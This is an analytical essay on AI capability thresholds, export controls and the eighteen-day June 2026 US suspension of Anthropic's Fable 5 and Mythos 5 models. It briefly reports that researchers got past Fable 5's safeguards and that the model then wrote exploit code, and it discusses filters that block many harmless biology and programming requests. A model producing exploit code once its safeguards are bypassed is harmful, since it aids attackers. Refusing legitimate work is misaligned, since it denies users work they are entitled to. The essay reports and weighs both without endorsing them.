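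Anthropic doesn't commit to particular tests, saying that AI is changing too quickly for it to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its own experts write a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final judgement. The policy requires an outside review only in some circumstances, though the Trust can ask for one.

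This flexibility is understandable, but it makes the thresholds hard for outsiders to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticises the High threshold for not making clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people had the relevant background, the threshold could mean enabling 100 of them or all one million.

Developers often apply safeguards when they are unsure of a model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk, including the smallest and cheapest. After testing a later model for cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded only that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. This precaution is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it means a model may be judged to have crossed a threshold because the tests were inconclusive.

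A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). Under the company's 2025 framework, a Critical rating stops development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI did not set a threshold of this kind for nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that basic design information is public, but said that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Secrecy can therefore still be a problem when testers judge a model's abilities. They no longer need to trace an answer's sources, but they still need someone who knows whether the answer would work.

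### Eighteen days in June

The US government took a similar approach in June 2026, when it restricted two models because of what they might help people do. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of these safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

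On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone.

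In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The tests support its claim that this bypass gave users nothing new, but they don't show that another bypass would be as harmless. A government worried about the underlying model could reasonably see the filters' failure as a warning. Anthropic answers that it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the bypass let through only requests of this kind.

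On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

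The government's full reasons are still uncertain. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, written three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) noted that the letter was not public. He also mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

### The model as the controlled item

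The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown, the department relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. It also relied, the firm says, on a rule in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

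Lawyers at Mayer Brown called the June order novel partly because it seemed to control the model itself. Earlier measures had applied to a model's weights or source code, which a company can avoid exporting by keeping the files in the country. A rule about outputs, such as the one on technical data, applies only to answers with controlled content. The June order required a licence whether the user was a foreign hacker or a Canadian lawyer who wanted Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

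The EAR fit general-purpose models badly. They control technology "required" to develop, produce or use a particular item, but the letter didn't identify any item for which these models were required. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before today's AI. Export controls can also cover software specially designed for a controlled item. SIPRI warns that controls can't cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

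For the first time, the department also treated remote access as an export. BIS, the part of the department that runs the EAR, had taken the opposite view in its advisory opinions on cloud computing. The department used a rule tied to specific countries to require licences for foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. The firm suggests that BIS may have been concerned only with these models' ability to help with cyberattacks, and wasn't claiming power over AI models in general.

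The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company whose employees in Canada had lost access, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that the company had built its platform around Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act.

As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on Legion's arguments. The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which may have left the judge with little to decide. The order's legality is therefore largely untested, and BIS could try to use the same powers again.

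### Weights, deployment and access

In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed controls on advanced chips and some model weights. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the first tier would need no licence, the second could usually expect to get one, and the third, which included China, could expect a refusal. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it, but didn't formally withdraw it until November 2026.

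China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

| Measure | What it controls | Does a foreign user of an online chatbot need to worry? |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips and some model weights | No, if the weights stay where they are |
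| US directive, June 2026 | Two named models, including remote access | Yes |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Listed technologies, including deployment of restricted models overseas | No |

Someone who wants only an unpublished conclusion doesn't need the model's weights. In the earlier example, a foreign engineer could get the coating's drying time from a chatbot whose weights never left the United States. Controls on weights do make it harder to remove a model's safeguards or fine-tune it for a new purpose. Restricting foreign access to the model can stop the engineer, but it also stops everyone else abroad from using the model for anything.

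The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so rules that regulate models can still include a public-information exclusion. That exclusion might exempt an open-weight model because anyone can download it, even though the model could produce conclusions that nobody has published.

### The cost to harmless users

Developers can restrict an ability more narrowly than the June order did, by blocking one subject and leaving the rest of the model available. This can still block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's tests showed Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and passed them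 to a less capable model.

In August Anthropic introduced a more precise filter, which passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model in the company's tests. Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers can't use it for much of their work. Anthropic plans to give approved researchers more access.

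The filter is hard to refine because legitimate and harmful projects can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the organism they want to protect people from. A filter that doesn't account for the user's purpose will block some of this work, and one that does will make mistakes because malicious users can lie about their purpose.

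A rule that judges answers can be more lenient with published information, because a published fact about snake venom would remain available to everyone even if the model refused to give it. But a user could ask for published facts one at a time and have the model combine them into something dangerous. Anthropic's approach prevents more of this, but it also makes the model refuse some questions that a library could answer.

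Restrictions by nationality also affect users' privacy, because a developer that wants to keep serving people in its home country has to find out who they are. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June shutdown so that it could collect information about users' citizenship.

### Ability compared with what?

Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. Under an incremental-risk test, the government asks whether a model materially expands what an adversary could already do. Under a capability-based test, it asks only whether the model has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. In its defence in June, Anthropic argued that other models could find and exploit the same flaws, which is relevant only under the incremental-risk test.

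Hoefer gives a serious argument for each test. Restricting something that anyone can get elsewhere burdens American companies and their customers while denying an adversary very little, which favours the incremental test. But a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model offers something new may mean acting too late. He also suspects that agencies will drift towards the capability-based test because it is easier to run than the incremental test, which requires up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model in the world.

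The developers' thresholds fall between the two. They compare a model with what people could do a few years ago, so a dangerous ability doesn't become acceptable just because every new model has it. This baseline seems better than either extreme for deciding when to apply safeguards. It is less useful for deciding whether to recall a product, because then it matters a lot whether users can switch to another one.

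Each of these tests requires a reliable measure of what people can do with a model. In the uplift trials, models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with written biology questions but did not significantly help them with the core laboratory tasks. A regulator could reasonably cite the first result to justify restricting those models, and a developer could cite the second to justify releasing them. Better trials would narrow the disagreement, but they take months, and the companies that run most of the tests also profit from releasing the models.

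An agreed standard would help more than further argument about one model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models, but when Hoefer wrote, no published standard set out which findings would lead to which restrictions. An executive order of 2 June had set up a scheme for voluntary pre-release government reviews lasting up to 30 days, and called for criteria to identify models with heightened cybersecurity risks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical limits in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know them.

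After the June shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score safeguard failures. The proposed score depends on how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, so the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure. That may be the right result, but governments have good reason not to leave the scoring entirely to AI companies, because a low score could keep their products on sale.

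Ability-based rules also can't fully replace rules about answers. OpenAI's framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while export controls cover many technical details that could never cause harm on that scale. A model could fall well below every threshold in the table and still give a foreign engineer an export-controlled drying time. Its developer would still need to know whether that answer counted as published.
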